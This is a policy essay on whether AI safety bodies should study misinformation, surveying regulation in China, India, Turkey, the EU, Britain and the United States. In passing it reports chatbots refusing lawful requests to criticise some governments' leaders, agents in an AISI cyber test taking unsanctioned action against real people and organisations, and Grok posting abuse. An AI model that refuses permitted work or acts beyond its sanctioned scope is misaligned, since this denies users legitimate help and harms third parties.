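Some governments openly regulate political content in their AI rules. China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to subvert the state. The same article bans false and harmful information, so misinformation and dissent fall under one rule. According to Human Rights in China's *China's DeepSeek AI Model Toes the Party Line*, developers train these values into their models and add keyword filters, which restrict subjects such as Tibet and the Uyghurs for users both in China and abroad.

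A Chinese standards committee set numerical thresholds for the rule in February 2024, in a document on basic "security" requirements (the Chinese word also means safety). A developer must test its model on questions from a bank of at least 2,000, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of a list of questions that it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of a second list, which includes questions about China's political system and history. The last requirement stops developers from avoiding politics altogether, so their chatbots have to discuss the political system in ways the state accepts.

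China Media Project's *How AI Is Tested for Loyalty* (2025) found that Chinese developers routinely report scores on two domestic benchmarks, C-Eval and CMMLU. Companies including DeepSeek and Tencent claim scores in the 80s or 90s. The benchmarks' makers wanted to correct a Western slant in existing tests, which was a reasonable aim and similar to the complaint behind Trump's order. But both benchmarks include questions on the political system, so a model's general knowledge score depends partly on giving answers that Beijing considers politically correct.

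Democratic governments can move quickly from objecting to one AI answer to issuing a general rule, as India's did in 2024. In February a user asked Google's Gemini whether Narendra Modi, the prime minister, was a fascist, and it replied that some experts had described his policies that way. A junior minister, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, said publicly that the answer broke Indian law. On 1 March the technology ministry issued an advisory telling platforms to ensure their AI models did not permit bias or threaten the integrity of elections, and to get the government's permission before offering "unreliable" models to Indians. After protests from start-ups and investors, the ministry replaced the advisory on 15 March with one that did not require permission.

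Google said it had worked quickly to address the problem and that Gemini might be unreliable on current events. Later in March it announced that Gemini would answer fewer questions about the Indian election. It was also restricting election answers in other countries, so the minister's complaint can't be the only reason. Still, the ministry used the terms "bias" and "unreliable", which any AI safety body would also use.

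In July 2025 a court in Ankara blocked some of the posts that Grok, the chatbot built into X, had written about President Erdoğan, his late mother and Atatürk, the republic's founder. Prosecutors opened an investigation. Some of the posts were crude abuse, because Grok's developer had recently told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Insulting the president is a crime in Turkey, and the court treated the chatbot's output much as it treats a citizen's. The court acted through criminal law and needed no AI rules to do so.

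The Future of Free Speech's 2025 report *That Violates My Policies* compared AI laws in six jurisdictions, ranking the United States first for free expression and China last. Turkey was not among the six. The ranking covers law much better than informal pressure, and in most of the American examples above the government was buying AI, scoring models or interpreting existing law. None of the examples from these countries involves a safety body that inherited a narrow misinformation remit and widened it. They show that governments under political pressure use whatever tools they have, and can easily broaden the meaning of words such as "safety" and "bias".

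### Models that decline to criticise some governments

A government's rules on speech can also affect chatbots in countries where the rules don't apply. In July 2026 the Oversight Board, a partly independent body that Meta created to review its content decisions, published a study of ten commercial models from companies including Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI. According to *AI chatbots are at risk of spreading government restrictions on online speech*, an Associated Press report published by WCBI, the Board wrote seven requests involving political criticism, such as making a critical pamphlet, writing a limerick or giving reasons to join a protest. It posed them in English, as a user in Australia, about authorities in permissive and restrictive countries.

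Taken together, the models were much more likely to criticize authorities in places such as Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States than in Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand or Turkey. Claude would write a pamphlet against Donald Trump or King Charles, but not against the king of Thailand or China's leader. A demonstrator in Brisbane would therefore get less help with a protest about Saudi Arabia than with one about Britain, though both are legal in Brisbane.

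The Board admitted that it could not determine the cause. It suggested that models may have absorbed biases from their training data, and that companies may have weighed legal risks. Bias from the data would not be anyone's decision, but if companies were being cautious, foreign law has changed what Australians can get from an American product, perhaps without any official contacting the company. An outsider can't easily tell which explanation is right. A tester might be able to by querying the model as it was before its developer trained it to be safe and helpful, because a refusal that appears only after that training must come from the developer's choices. AISI has sometimes had this kind of access, which is one of the better reasons for a public body to work on this subject.

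The study was also small. If the Board put each request to each model once, it had 70 answers per country. That is enough to compare two groups of countries broadly, but not to make firm claims about a single country or model. Meta funds the Board, and Meta's model was among the ten.

A separate team of American academics, writing in *Nature* in May 2026, found that a chatbot's answer can depend on the language of the question. ChatGPT answered in English that China is not generally considered a democracy, but in Chinese it said this depends on how one defines the word. The researchers found no evidence that governments had deliberately tried to influence chatbots, though they expected attempts. Instead, state media make up a large part of the available training text in some languages.

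The American free-speech group FIRE welcomed the Oversight Board's work. In *FIRE weighs in on Oversight Board AI report* (The Eternally Radical Idea, 2026), it wrote that companies have a moral duty not to spread despots' speech restrictions to users elsewhere. It objected that models say too little and wanted companies to act. FIRE has opposed government oversight of what models may say. That is consistent with welcoming the Board's work, because the Board can embarrass a company but, unlike a government, can't withhold a contract.

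### Whether an open mandate would be safer

Supporters of a misinformation remit can also cite most of these examples, because governments test what chatbots say about politics whether or not anyone has given them the job. NewsGuard cites a memo, seen by Reuters, showing that the State and Commerce departments were scoring Chinese models on party narratives before CAISI published anything. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *Chinese artificial intelligence distorts perceptions* describes a test in which DeepSeek answered fairly neutrally about Estonia's independence in 1991 but became more ideological and evasive as the questions approached the present. Supporters argue that if such tests will happen anyway, it is better for a public body to do them under a written mandate, with published questions and methods.

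The two American efforts differed in openness. The public learned of the departments' scoring through a leak. CAISI published a definition of its score and a warning about comparability, so outsiders can dispute its method and see, for example, that the score may miss refusals. CAISI was not fully open, since NIST said that some of the benchmarks in the DeepSeek evaluation were private.

Secrecy is also a problem with the government's stronger powers. On 12 June 2026, federal officials used national security powers to order Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access to its two newest models, and did not publish the order. In *The online 'safety' trap*, published in The Eternally Radical Idea, FIRE's president, Greg Lukianoff, accepted that there may have been good reasons for the order, but feared that officials could also use such a "kill switch" on models that contradict or embarrass them.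 The order did not involve a misinformation remit, so removing misinformation from safety bodies' remits would not remove this power.

An open mandate would not stop a minister from ordering secret tests as well as published ones. The next government could also stop publishing results. CAISI published narrative scores in September and December 2025 but none in its three evaluations of Chinese models between May and July 2026, and it needed nobody's permission to stop. If Congress or Parliament wrote the duty to publish into law, a new minister couldn't drop it so quietly, although a new majority could repeal it.

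Outsiders already do much of this work publicly. University researchers, NewsGuard and the Oversight Board have all tested political answers, and their results sometimes disagree in useful ways that a single official score would hide. NewsGuard tested five Chinese models on ten false claims from pro-China sources and found nearly identical behaviour in English and Mandarin, whereas CAISI found a large gap between the languages for Kimi K2 Thinking. Both could be right, since they tested different models with different questions and NewsGuard used only ten claims.

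Publishing a test's method protects speech only where people can safely criticize the questions and where courts, newspapers or elections can make officials change them. China's committee published its method in more detail than CAISI did, including the percentage of questions a chatbot must refuse, but Chinese developers still have to pass the test.

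## Whether other bodies are better placed

Some people who don't fear censorship still want AI safety bodies to leave misinformation to other public bodies. They see the safety bodies as small technical organisations that do their best work on a few severe risks and have no special expertise in disputed facts. The safety bodies also depend on politicians for money and on developers for access, and could lose both in a row over immigration or vaccines.

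### Staff, money and AISI's criteria

CAISI faces a much harder choice between subjects than AISI because it has much less funding. According to a New York Times report reprinted in 2026 by The Indian Express, AISI had roughly 100 employees and £360 million of government backing, apparently over several years. CAISI was to receive about $10 million for the year. In October 2026 the British government announced another £120 million for AISI, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

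The objection about money is strong in the United States and fairly weak in Britain. AISI pays staff below its senior leaders up to £145,000 a year. Ten misinformation researchers on that salary would cost £1.45 million a year, a little over 1% of the new money if AISI spent it all in one year, or under 4% of each year's share if it spread the money over three. Ten people on the equivalent American salary, about $195,000, would take nearly a fifth of CAISI's annual budget. Computing and volunteers would cost extra in both countries.

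Skilled people and managers' attention may be scarcer than money. The AI Security Institute (AISI) competes for engineers with companies that offer multimillion-dollar pay, although a psychologist who designs persuasion experiments would probably not otherwise be looking for software flaws. AISI's managers also have urgent problems to deal with. AISI disclosed on its blog in 2026 that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations", and in October it was still listing unfinished security work.

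Judging by the same blog, AISI seems to have fitted research on human influence around its main work. Of about 40 posts between February and late October 2026, two carry the Human Influence label. One introduced a test, in five languages and in both text and speech, of whether AI systems admit to being AI when asked. The other reported that the way users phrase a question affects how much a model flatters them. Post counts are a crude measure of effort, but the list gives no sign that this research has displaced work on cyber or biology.

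After the Institute was renamed, Bhatti wrote in *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions* that its focus had "always been primarily on extreme risks", which is still an accurate description. She works for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours faster adoption of AI, and thought this focus was too narrow.

Misinformation partly meets the AI Security Institute's own criteria for what to work on. Besides severity, its agenda gives weight to risks that the most advanced AI makes particularly worse, and to solutions that a government-backed research organisation can best deliver.

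- Wrong voting deadlines (case A) do badly on both. Older and weaker models make these mistakes too, and non-profits already audit them.
- A foreign service running thousands of personas (case B) does well. More capable models can keep up more convincing conversations with less supervision, and a government has intelligence about who is behind them.
- Persuasion falls in between. In AISI's own experiments, cheap post-training could make up for much of a model's lack of scale.

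### Expertise and goodwill

AISI has hired social scientists as well as specialists in cybersecurity and biology, and has shown it can measure persuasion. But judging contested claims is a different skill, and the questionable answers in its researchers' reference set suggest that AISI is no better at it than other careful people.

For other subjects, AISI borrows expertise from government partners such as the National Cyber Security Centre. That would work for case A, because the Electoral Commission, the independent body that oversees British elections, could supply the deadlines. It would work badly for case D, because the natural partner is the health department, whose advice the chatbot disagrees with.

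The fear of losing political support has an American precedent. In its 2026 budget request, the White House asked Congress to cut about $491 million from CISA and linked the agency to a "Censorship Industrial Complex". Flagging posts was a small sideline that CISA had already given up, but it became a reason to cut funding for the whole agency.

Britain provides no such example. AISI published its persuasion study in *Science* in December 2025 and received its extra £120 million less than a year later. Ministers probably gave the money because of cyber-attacks and biological threats, but they did so despite the study.

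Developers could also withdraw the access they now give voluntarily. AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States with access to Anthropic's Mythos when the company announced it in April 2026. A company that expected AISI to publish a score for its chatbot's politics might give it less access next time. Developers have so far continued to cooperate on milder subjects. Microsoft, for example, signed a partnership with AISI in May 2026 that includes research on societal resilience. No developer appears to have refused access over research on persuasion, though such refusals would probably stay private.

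### Who covers misinformation in Britain

The objection that other bodies are better placed succeeds only if one of them does the work. When ministers narrowed AISI's remit in 2025, neither of the two programmes Kyle pointed to elsewhere in his department covered misinformation.

After Andy Burnham became prime minister on 20 July 2026, his government abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and split its work among three departments. A minister quoted by Computer Weekly said that AISI would move to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates work across government. The enlarged Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) took on "information resilience and online harms", according to Privacy Laws & Business' *DSIT scrapped and new AI minister appointed*. Verdict's *The fall of DSIT* reported that DCMS would continue the government's work on misinformation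 and disinformation.

A British government department is therefore responsible for misinformation, but it is no longer the one that runs AISI. The defence and security think tank RUSI welcomed the change in *Burnham’s Opportunity to Rethink Information Resilience* because it brought scattered responsibilities under one lead. The Institute for Government, which studies how Whitehall works, called the break-up a mistake and warned that coordination would be harder across three departments. Both judgments seem reasonable. Policy on false content may become more coherent, but the officials responsible for it now work in a different department from the people who can test AI models.

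The split may ease one worry about speech. Developers are less likely to confuse requests from the team that used to flag posts to social media companies with AISI's if that team went to DCMS with the rest of the information work. But AISI has moved closer to the prime minister, which makes it harder to present as a neutral laboratory.

### What Ofcom can do about falsehood

Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, enforces the Online Safety Act 2023. The Act requires social media and search companies to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content on their services, and to protect children from some lawful content. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

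Most false statements are legal, so the Act gives adults little protection against them. An earlier version of the bill would have made the largest platforms set out how they would treat some content that is lawful but harmful to adults. Ministers dropped those duties in November 2022 after critics, many of them Conservative MPs, said the duties would lead to censorship. The biggest platforms must still apply their own published rules consistently. Parliament told Ofcom to set up an advisory committee on misinformation and disinformation, but the committee can't order companies to do anything.

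The Act did create one crime of falsehood, the false communications offence. A prosecutor in England, Wales or Northern Ireland has to prove that a person

- sent a message containing information the person knew to be false,
- intended it to cause physical or psychological harm, beyond the trivial, to its likely audience, and
- had no reasonable excuse.

Recognised news publishers are exempt. Police and prosecutors enforce the offence against individuals, while Ofcom checks that platforms remove such messages once they know about them. Platforms must take precautions in advance against fraud and foreign interference, which are on a separate list of priority offences. Cases G and B are therefore more central to Ofcom's work than an ordinary lie.

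During the riots of August 2024, a man in Derby pretended on a TikTok livestream that rioters were chasing him, and a court jailed him for three months under the Online Safety Act's new false communications offence. He plainly knew that his claim was false. People who spread the false name of the Southport attacker may have believed it, which is a defence. Police arrested one woman over an early post but later dropped the case for lack of evidence. The House of Commons science committee concluded in July 2025 that the Act, even if fully in force, would have made little difference to the misleading content that spread that summer.

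Ofcom's response to a later crisis fits this limit. After a knife attack in Belfast on 8 June 2026 led to unrest, Ofcom wrote to online services about their duties. Its *Online Safety industry bulletin* (2026) describes the letter as a reminder about illegal activity, such as stirring up hatred or provoking violence.

### Chatbots under the Online Safety Act

Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) explains that the UK's Online Safety Act covers a chatbot only if it lets users share content with one another, searches more than one website or database, or can produce pornography. If a chatbot that searches the web and one that does none of these things gave a teenager the same instructions for self-harm, the Act would cover only the first.

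This gap affected an Ofcom investigation. In early February 2026 the regulator decided not to investigate xAI over its standalone Grok app, but continued to investigate the social media platform X, according to CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow.

The Crime and Policing Act, which became law in April 2026, lets ministers close the gap by extending the Online Safety Act to AI services through regulations. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026) says that ministers may use the power only to reduce the risks from illegal AI-generated content and from the use of AI to commit or assist priority offences. They must consult first, and Parliament must approve the regulations. In late November 2026, Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* still described the new duties on AI services as something the government planned to introduce, and said that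 some chatbots remained outside the regime.

The new duties would cover very little misinformation. Neither the wrong registration deadline in case A nor the disputed health advice in case D breaks any law. Taylor Wessing's *The applicability of the Online Safety Act to generative AI* notes that a service has no duty to act on output that doesn't meet the definition of illegal content.

That definition causes further trouble because many offences depend on what a person knew or intended. In March 2026, a speaker in the House of Lords wanted ministers to promise that the regulations would remove the need to prove human intent for AI-generated content (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2026). This makes sense for bomb-making instructions, which are equally dangerous whoever or whatever wrote them. But without the requirements of knowledge and intent, the false communications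 offence would cover any false message that harms someone, including an honest mistake. Someone would then have to decide whether the chatbot in case D was wrong.

Chatbots' lawful errors about health could matter a good deal. In the survey that Ofcom published in November 2026, 64% of adults had used a chatbot in the past six months, and a quarter of those users, or about 16% of all adults surveyed, had looked up medical advice. Another regulator may be better suited to this subject than Ofcom or AISI. Osborne Clarke's *Digital regulation* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the previous government promised to work with the health department and the medicines regulator on services that give "dangerous, misleading or unverified mental health advice". Ministers would have considered banning some of these services. The medicines regulator knows how to judge whether a treatment works, and a general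 misinformation team does not. But a ban on "unverified" advice could also cover correct advice that officials had not yet accepted. Burnham's government had not said by the end of July whether it would go ahead.

Ofcom is also starting to test chatbots itself. Its researchers planned to test finished products from the outside in 2026, by creating fictional accounts for teenagers and adults and seeing how AI services responded to them.

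### The European Union's two laws

The EU regulates the model and the service under separate laws. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning risks large enough to affect the EU as a whole. In July 2025, the European Commission published a code of practice that developers can sign to show that they comply. It lists four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber-attacks; and harmful manipulation.

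The code describes harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. Developers must test for it, decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and send a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. Case B fits the description well, but Case A does not, because a chatbot that gets a date wrong is not distorting beliefs strategically. Since August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers may decline to sign the code, as Meta did, but they must then show in another way that they comply.

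The Digital Services Act covers what happens when people use a large service. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Act, making it the first AI chatbot to receive such a designation (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). The Commission gave ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties (European Commission, 2026, *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*). The threshold for designation is 45 million average monthly users in the EU, and OpenAI had disclosed 120.4 million for ChatGPT's search feature almost a year before the designation.

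The delay came partly because lawyers disagreed about whether ChatGPT was legally a search engine, since it writes an answer whereas a traditional search engine returns links. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argued in February that it was, because the law should look at what the service does for its users. Search Engine Journal reported that the Commission reasoned along similar lines, with ChatGPT's ability to answer questions as one of the grounds.

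OpenAI will have to assess, at least once a year, whether ChatGPT spreads illegal content or has foreseeable harmful effects on elections, public debate, public health, children or fundamental rights, including freedom of expression. It must take reasonable steps to reduce those risks, pay for an independent audit and give approved researchers access to data. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

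For case A, OpenAI would have to ask whether wrong voting information could harm an election. It might then link to the electoral authority's website, as the Commission recommended in its 2024 guidelines on elections. The law does not order anyone to delete a lawful falsehood, but it lets the Commission decide whether the company has done enough, so a cautious company may restrict more than the law requires.

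Officials can also use this power informally. In August 2024, just before Elon Musk interviewed Donald Trump on X, Thierry Breton, then the commissioner responsible for the Digital Services Act, published a letter reminding Musk of X's duties under the law. The Commission said it had not approved the letter's timing or wording. The reminder sounded like a threat because Breton had legal power behind him. In December 2025 the US State Department barred him from getting a visa, accusing him of pressing American companies to censor. A safety body that joined this dispute would face some of the same political backlash.

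### Safety bodies that include the subject

Japan's AI Safety Institute explicitly covers misinformation. In September 2024 it published a voluntary guide that sets out ten perspectives for evaluating the safety of AI systems, one of which is preventing misinformation, disinformation and manipulation. The guide gives developers and companies questions to ask about their own systems. The institute doesn't grade the answers, and companies decide for themselves what counts as false. This avoids a state list of accepted claims, but outsiders learn little about how well any particular model does.

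Canada set up its AI safety institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. Part of the money goes through CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, to university teams, which have studied fake evidence in court and foreign disinformation. Independent academics choose the methods. A minister who dislikes a result can still cut the programme, but it is harder for officials to tell academics which claims to mark as false.

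Australia announced its AI safety institute in November 2025 with a broad task that includes both the harms people experience from AI and the dangers of advanced models. Misinformation was not among its headline subjects. A year earlier, the government had withdrawn a bill that would have let the media regulator enforce misinformation standards on digital platforms, because the Senate would not pass it. Critics had attacked the bill as a threat to free speech, so the subject was contentious even when the plan was to give it to a content regulator.

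The safety bodies also worked together on part of the subject. Ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the EU, launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024, and the network made the risks of synthetic content one of its first priorities. Governments and foundations announced more than $11 million for research on synthetic content. Much of that research concerns ways to label AI-generated images or trace their origin, which would help in case C.

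The network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its joint test in July 2025 covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats from AI agents, and its 2026 meetings, including one in Seoul in July, were about how to evaluate AI systems well. Synthetic content seems to have become a lower priority, perhaps because of American politics, or only because agents quickly became a more urgent problem.

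### Testing and enforcement, apart and together

The arrangements differ most in what happens after an official finds a problem.

| Body | Access to models | Power over companies | Independence | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Voluntary, sometimes before release | None | In the Cabinet Office, under ministers | No set route |
| CAISI | Voluntary, sometimes before release | None, though its parent department controls exports | In the Commerce Department | No set route |
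| Ofcom | Can demand information from regulated services | Fines up to 10% of revenue | Separate from ministers, who appoint its chair | Upper Tribunal |
| EU AI Office | Can demand information and evaluate models | Fines up to 3% of turnover | Part of the Commission | EU courts |
| Commission, under the Digital Services Act | Can demand data and explanations of algorithms | Fines up to 6% of turnover | Part of the Commission | EU courts |

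Separating testing from enforcement helps the tester. A developer can show AISI an unreleased model knowing that AISI can't fine it, so its engineers may speak more frankly. But AISI's findings can then lead to no action. If AISI discovered that a popular chatbot was unusually good at misleading people about lawful matters, Ofcom would have no duty to enforce, and DCMS would have no power over the company. AISI could only tell the developer or the public.

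Keeping the bodies separate also limits what each one knows. AISI's researchers don't receive information on how the top models are trained, according to the New York Times report, and Ofcom sees even less of a model before release. Each could learn from the other, but a developer might stop cooperating if it heard that AISI was passing test results for its models to a regulator. A government would have to decide in advance what AISI may share.

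A body that both tests and enforces doesn't need a company's goodwill. The AI Office can evaluate a model that its developer would prefer to keep private, and it can act on the result. But because it can enforce, every question it asks may sound like a warning, as Breton's letter did.

The stronger bodies nevertheless protect speech in one way that the weaker ones do not. When Ofcom fines a company, it has to give its reasons, and the company can appeal to a tribunal. An AISI test score is only information, so a company that disagrees with it has no obvious way to appeal. A British court could in principle review AISI's conduct, but it might find that the score had no legal effect. The company would have to argue with AISI in private or quietly change the model.

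Chatbot users have less recourse than people who post on online platforms under every arrangement. The Digital Services Act lets Reddit users complain when the platform removes their posts, and take the dispute to an outside body. Those rights apply to online platforms but not to search engines, so ChatGPT users lost them when the Commission classified it as a search engine. A user may not notice that ChatGPT has stopped discussing a subject, and if she does, she can complain to OpenAI only as an ordinary customer.

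## Ways to draw the line between safety and content regulation

A government that wants a safety body to study how AI misleads people, but not to police their opinions, needs written limits on that body's work. Officials, legislators and campaigners have suggested limits that amount to five tests.

- Legality: the body covers content only if the law already forbids it.
- Capability: the body studies what a model can do to people, such as change their views, and not which statements may circulate.
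- Actor: the body covers covert operations by hostile states and nobody else's speech.
- Severity: the body covers harm that is large and hard to reverse.
- Function: the body may measure and publish on any subject, but may never ask for lawful content to be removed or changed.

The function test is the odd one out, because it limits what the body does and leaves its subjects open.

### Who comes close to each test

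Most of these ideas come from writing about AI laws in general or about social media, so how they would apply to a safety body is often an inference.

FIRE's position is closest to the legality test. It argues that laws on fraud, defamation and election interference apply whether or not someone used AI, and that the person who broke the law is liable, not the tool. Its president, Greg Lukianoff, made a similar point about AI copies of people's voices in The Eternally Radical Idea, adding that courts could develop narrower rules for new kinds of abuse. FIRE was writing about what the state may punish, so it might still object to a state body that only studied unlawful content.

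British ministers seem to use legality and severity together. In 2025 Kyle described AISI's subjects as "serious AI risks with security implications", which is a severity test. The legality test is inferred from his examples, which range from biological weapons to fraud and all involve crimes. He never said that AISI must keep to unlawful content.

The AI Security Institute's plans are closer to the capability test. One aim of its Human Influence team is to tell developers and government partners how far AI systems "can persuade or deceive their users". The EU's code of practice combines capability with severity in its rules on harmful manipulation. But the EU does not apply either test consistently, since the Digital Services Act also covers the effects of lawful content.

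Congressional Republicans use the actor test when they criticise CISA. The Senate Commerce Committee faulted the agency for ignoring the difference between foreign and domestic sources of speech. This implies that foreign operations are a more acceptable target, although the committee did not say that officials may ask companies to remove foreign posts. The Trump administration applies a variant of the test to CAISI, whose foreign influence task depends on who built the model, not on who uses it.

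Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan's June 2026 draft bill, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), sets a precise threshold for severity. It defines a catastrophic risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion of damage. The harm must also occur in one of the ways the bill lists, such as help with a weapon or an AI system escaping its developer's control. The Cato Institute complained late in 2026 that no statute confines federal action to the riskier uses of AI. It would presumably welcome a severity limit, but it did not propose a threshold.

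The function test, or at least the half of it that restrains officials, has the widest support in American politics. In March 2026 the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked Congress to stop the government from coercing AI providers to ban, compel or alter content "based on partisan or ideological agendas". In June Ted Cruz and Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, introduced the U.S. Senate's *JAWBONE Act* (2026), which would ban such coercion whatever its motive. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Knight Institute Endorses Bipartisan Bill to Protect Against Government Jawboning* lists FIRE and the American Civil Liberties Union as fellow supporters. Cato also backs the bill, with reservations.

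However, these people want to stop officials from pressing companies, and not all of them accept that a safety body may measure whatever it likes. Cruz's committee, for example, treated NIST's testing programme as part of a censorship apparatus. The Decoder's *White House AI plan hands Big Tech the federal preemption* points out that pressing developers to avoid views that Trump dislikes would be political censorship, so the White House framework is hard to reconcile with his campaign against "woke AI".

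None of the British critics of AISI's narrowing endorses any of the tests outright. Full Fact is close to the function test because it prefers content-neutral responses to falsehood, such as labelling. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute objected to cutting subjects from AISI's scope, so he would probably dislike any test that selects subjects and could more easily accept one that only limits requests. Both readings are inferences.

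### The tests applied to the seven cases

In the table, "in" means that a safety body may work on the case under that test. Under the function test, the body may always measure, so the last column shows whether it may also ask a developer to make a change.

| Case | Legality | Capability | Actor | Severity | Function |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Chatbot gives the wrong registration deadline | Out | Disputed | Out | Disputed | Measure only |
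| B. Foreign service runs AI personas | In, in Britain | In | In | Disputed | Ask only about what is unlawful |
| C. Faked recording of a candidate | Depends on the words | In | Only if a hostile state made it | Disputed | Ask only if unlawful |
| D. Chatbot disputes health advice | Out | Out | Out | Disputed | Measure only |
| E. Chatbot tuned to persuade, often inaccurate | Usually out | In for persuasion, disputed for accuracy | Out | Disputed | Measure only |
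| F. Satirical video of a minister | Out | Disputed | Out | Out | Measure only |
| G. Messages impersonating a bank | In | In | Usually out | Disputed | Measure and ask |

Six of the seven severity cells are disputed, which suggests that the severity test does not settle cases well. Case A shows that a harm can be hard to reverse without being large. Suppose 100,000 voters ask a chatbot for a deadline and 12% get a wrong or outdated answer, the rate in the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's English audit. Suppose also that one in 20 of those people misses the deadline as a result, an invented figure because nobody has measured the real one. Then 600 people would irreversibly lose their vote in that election, but that is too few to change most elections.

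Case D is the most worrying. An official who believed the health advice would think the chatbot's answer could kill people, which is a severe and irreversible harm. The severity test measures how bad the harm would be if the answer were wrong, but not whether it is wrong. Used alone, it would treat Case D as a safety matter, and this is the case that critics of a misinformation remit fear most.

The severity of Case B is also uncertain, even though it looks like the easy case. The Senate Commerce Committee cites a 2023 New York University study of Russian operations on Twitter during the 2016 election, which found no meaningful link between seeing the posts and changes in people's attitudes or votes. If covert foreign campaigns usually have so little effect, the actor test covers a threat that may fail the severity test. However, the study looked only at posts, and AI personas that argue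 with people one at a time might have more effect.

Case F is disputed because the same video generator can produce satire and a convincing fake, and a tester scoring the generator can't separate the two. Under the capability test, the body therefore wouldn't review the satirist's video but would review the generator's ability to make it. In case A, the model did nothing to the voter except make a mistake, so the case is a capability problem only if accuracy counts as a capability.

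In the last column, a strict function test produces a perverse result. A wrong deadline is lawful content, so officials could publicly report the error but couldn't email the developer to ask for a correction, even though this restriction wouldn't protect anyone's opinions.

### Where each test fails

If a safety body could act only on illegal content, its mandate would depend on the law of the time and place. The Senate Commerce Committee notes that the Sedition Act of 1798 made it a crime to publish anything "false, scandalous, and malicious" against the American government, and that courts convicted ten people, including a member of Congress. Under a legality test, a safety body would have had a mandate over criticism of the president until the act expired in 1801. The test would also give different results in different countries today. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme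 Court struck down a law against lying about military medals and refused to treat false statements as generally unprotected. Britain criminalises more speech. Lukianoff cites a Telegraph figure of 13,000 arrests in 2024 under laws on online communications, which cover some grossly offensive or menacing messages. These are arrests, not convictions, but they suggest how much speech a British legality test could cover.

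A strict legality test also excludes too much. Legislators usually act after a harm has become familiar, and a safety body exists partly to notice harms before then. The test would have ruled out AISI's persuasion studies, because trying to change someone's mind about immigration is legal.

A body can measure how persuasive a model is without a list of correct answers, but measuring inaccuracy requires one, which brings back the reference-set problem, as it did in AISI's large persuasion study. The choice of topics can still bias persuasion scores. A body could test only how well models argue against the government's policies, find large effects, and publish a report that makes opposition look like manipulation. To guard against this, it could test both sides of each question, as AISI's team did when it assigned views at random in its trials with voters.

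The actor test works badly once citizens repeat what foreign accounts post. Suppose a foreign service runs 50 personas that post an accurate figure about hospital waiting lists, and 950 British people repeat it, so that citizens hold 95% of the accounts carrying the claim. A body that studies how the claim spreads is then mostly watching citizens, and if it asks a platform to act against the claim, it restricts their speech too. CISA's staff did not check whether the posts they forwarded came from abroad, and even careful staff might not have been able to tell. The evidence that a persona belongs to a foreign service is also often secret, so outsiders can't check whether the body has stayed within its remit.

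Drawing the line by severity fails because the word "harm" can be stretched. Lukianoff warns that "practically anything important enough to argue about can be repackaged as harmful to someone". A numerical threshold helps limit this. Under the definition in Obernolte and Trahan's draft, probably none of the seven cases would count. Case G could, but only if an AI system ran the thefts without meaningful human oversight and they totaled more than $1 billion. This definition protects speech very well, but it would leave the body almost no deception to study.

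The function test, read literally, would stop work that hardly anyone objects to, such as the advice AISI gives developers on refusing requests for help with crime. It is usually lawful to explain how embezzlers get past auditors, as an accounting lecturer might, and to discuss much of the information that could help someone build a weapon. A rule against ever asking for lawful content to change would therefore end much of AISI's ordinary safety work, unless it had an exception for practical help with serious crime.

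### Combining the tests

The most promising combination is capability and function. The body would measure what models can do to people, publish the results, and never ask a developer to drop a lawful claim. In case E, it would report that the tuned chatbot moves opinion by ten points and leave others to argue about the chatbot's claims. In case D, it would report nothing, because disagreeing with a health department is not a capability.

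Critics of this pair can say that publishing a government score has the same effect as a request, because a developer that wants contracts will try to improve its score whether or not anyone asks. The easiest way to improve a persuasion score could harm users. In the 2026 experiments, limiting the AI to shorter, slower replies removed its lead over the coached debaters, but also about two-thirds of its checkable claims. A developer could lower its public chatbot's persuasion score in the same way, and users would lose many claims, most of them probably accurate.

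This objection is serious, and the pair of tests doesn't fully resolve it, but two measures would weaken it. If the body tested both sides, the pressure would fall on every opinion equally, so a government couldn't use the score to favour its own side, which is the main danger of case D. The body could also publish findings about techniques and leave out company rankings. AISI's most useful results on persuasion were about techniques, such as the effect of post-training. Without rankings, the public would know less about the particular chatbots it uses, and some supporters of the research would think that too great a loss.

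Supporters object too, because the pair leaves out case A. Wrong voting information is the least controversial falsehood for officials to identify, and it would be odd for a remit to cover subtle persuasion but not a wrong election date. A narrow permission to check such facts would fix this.

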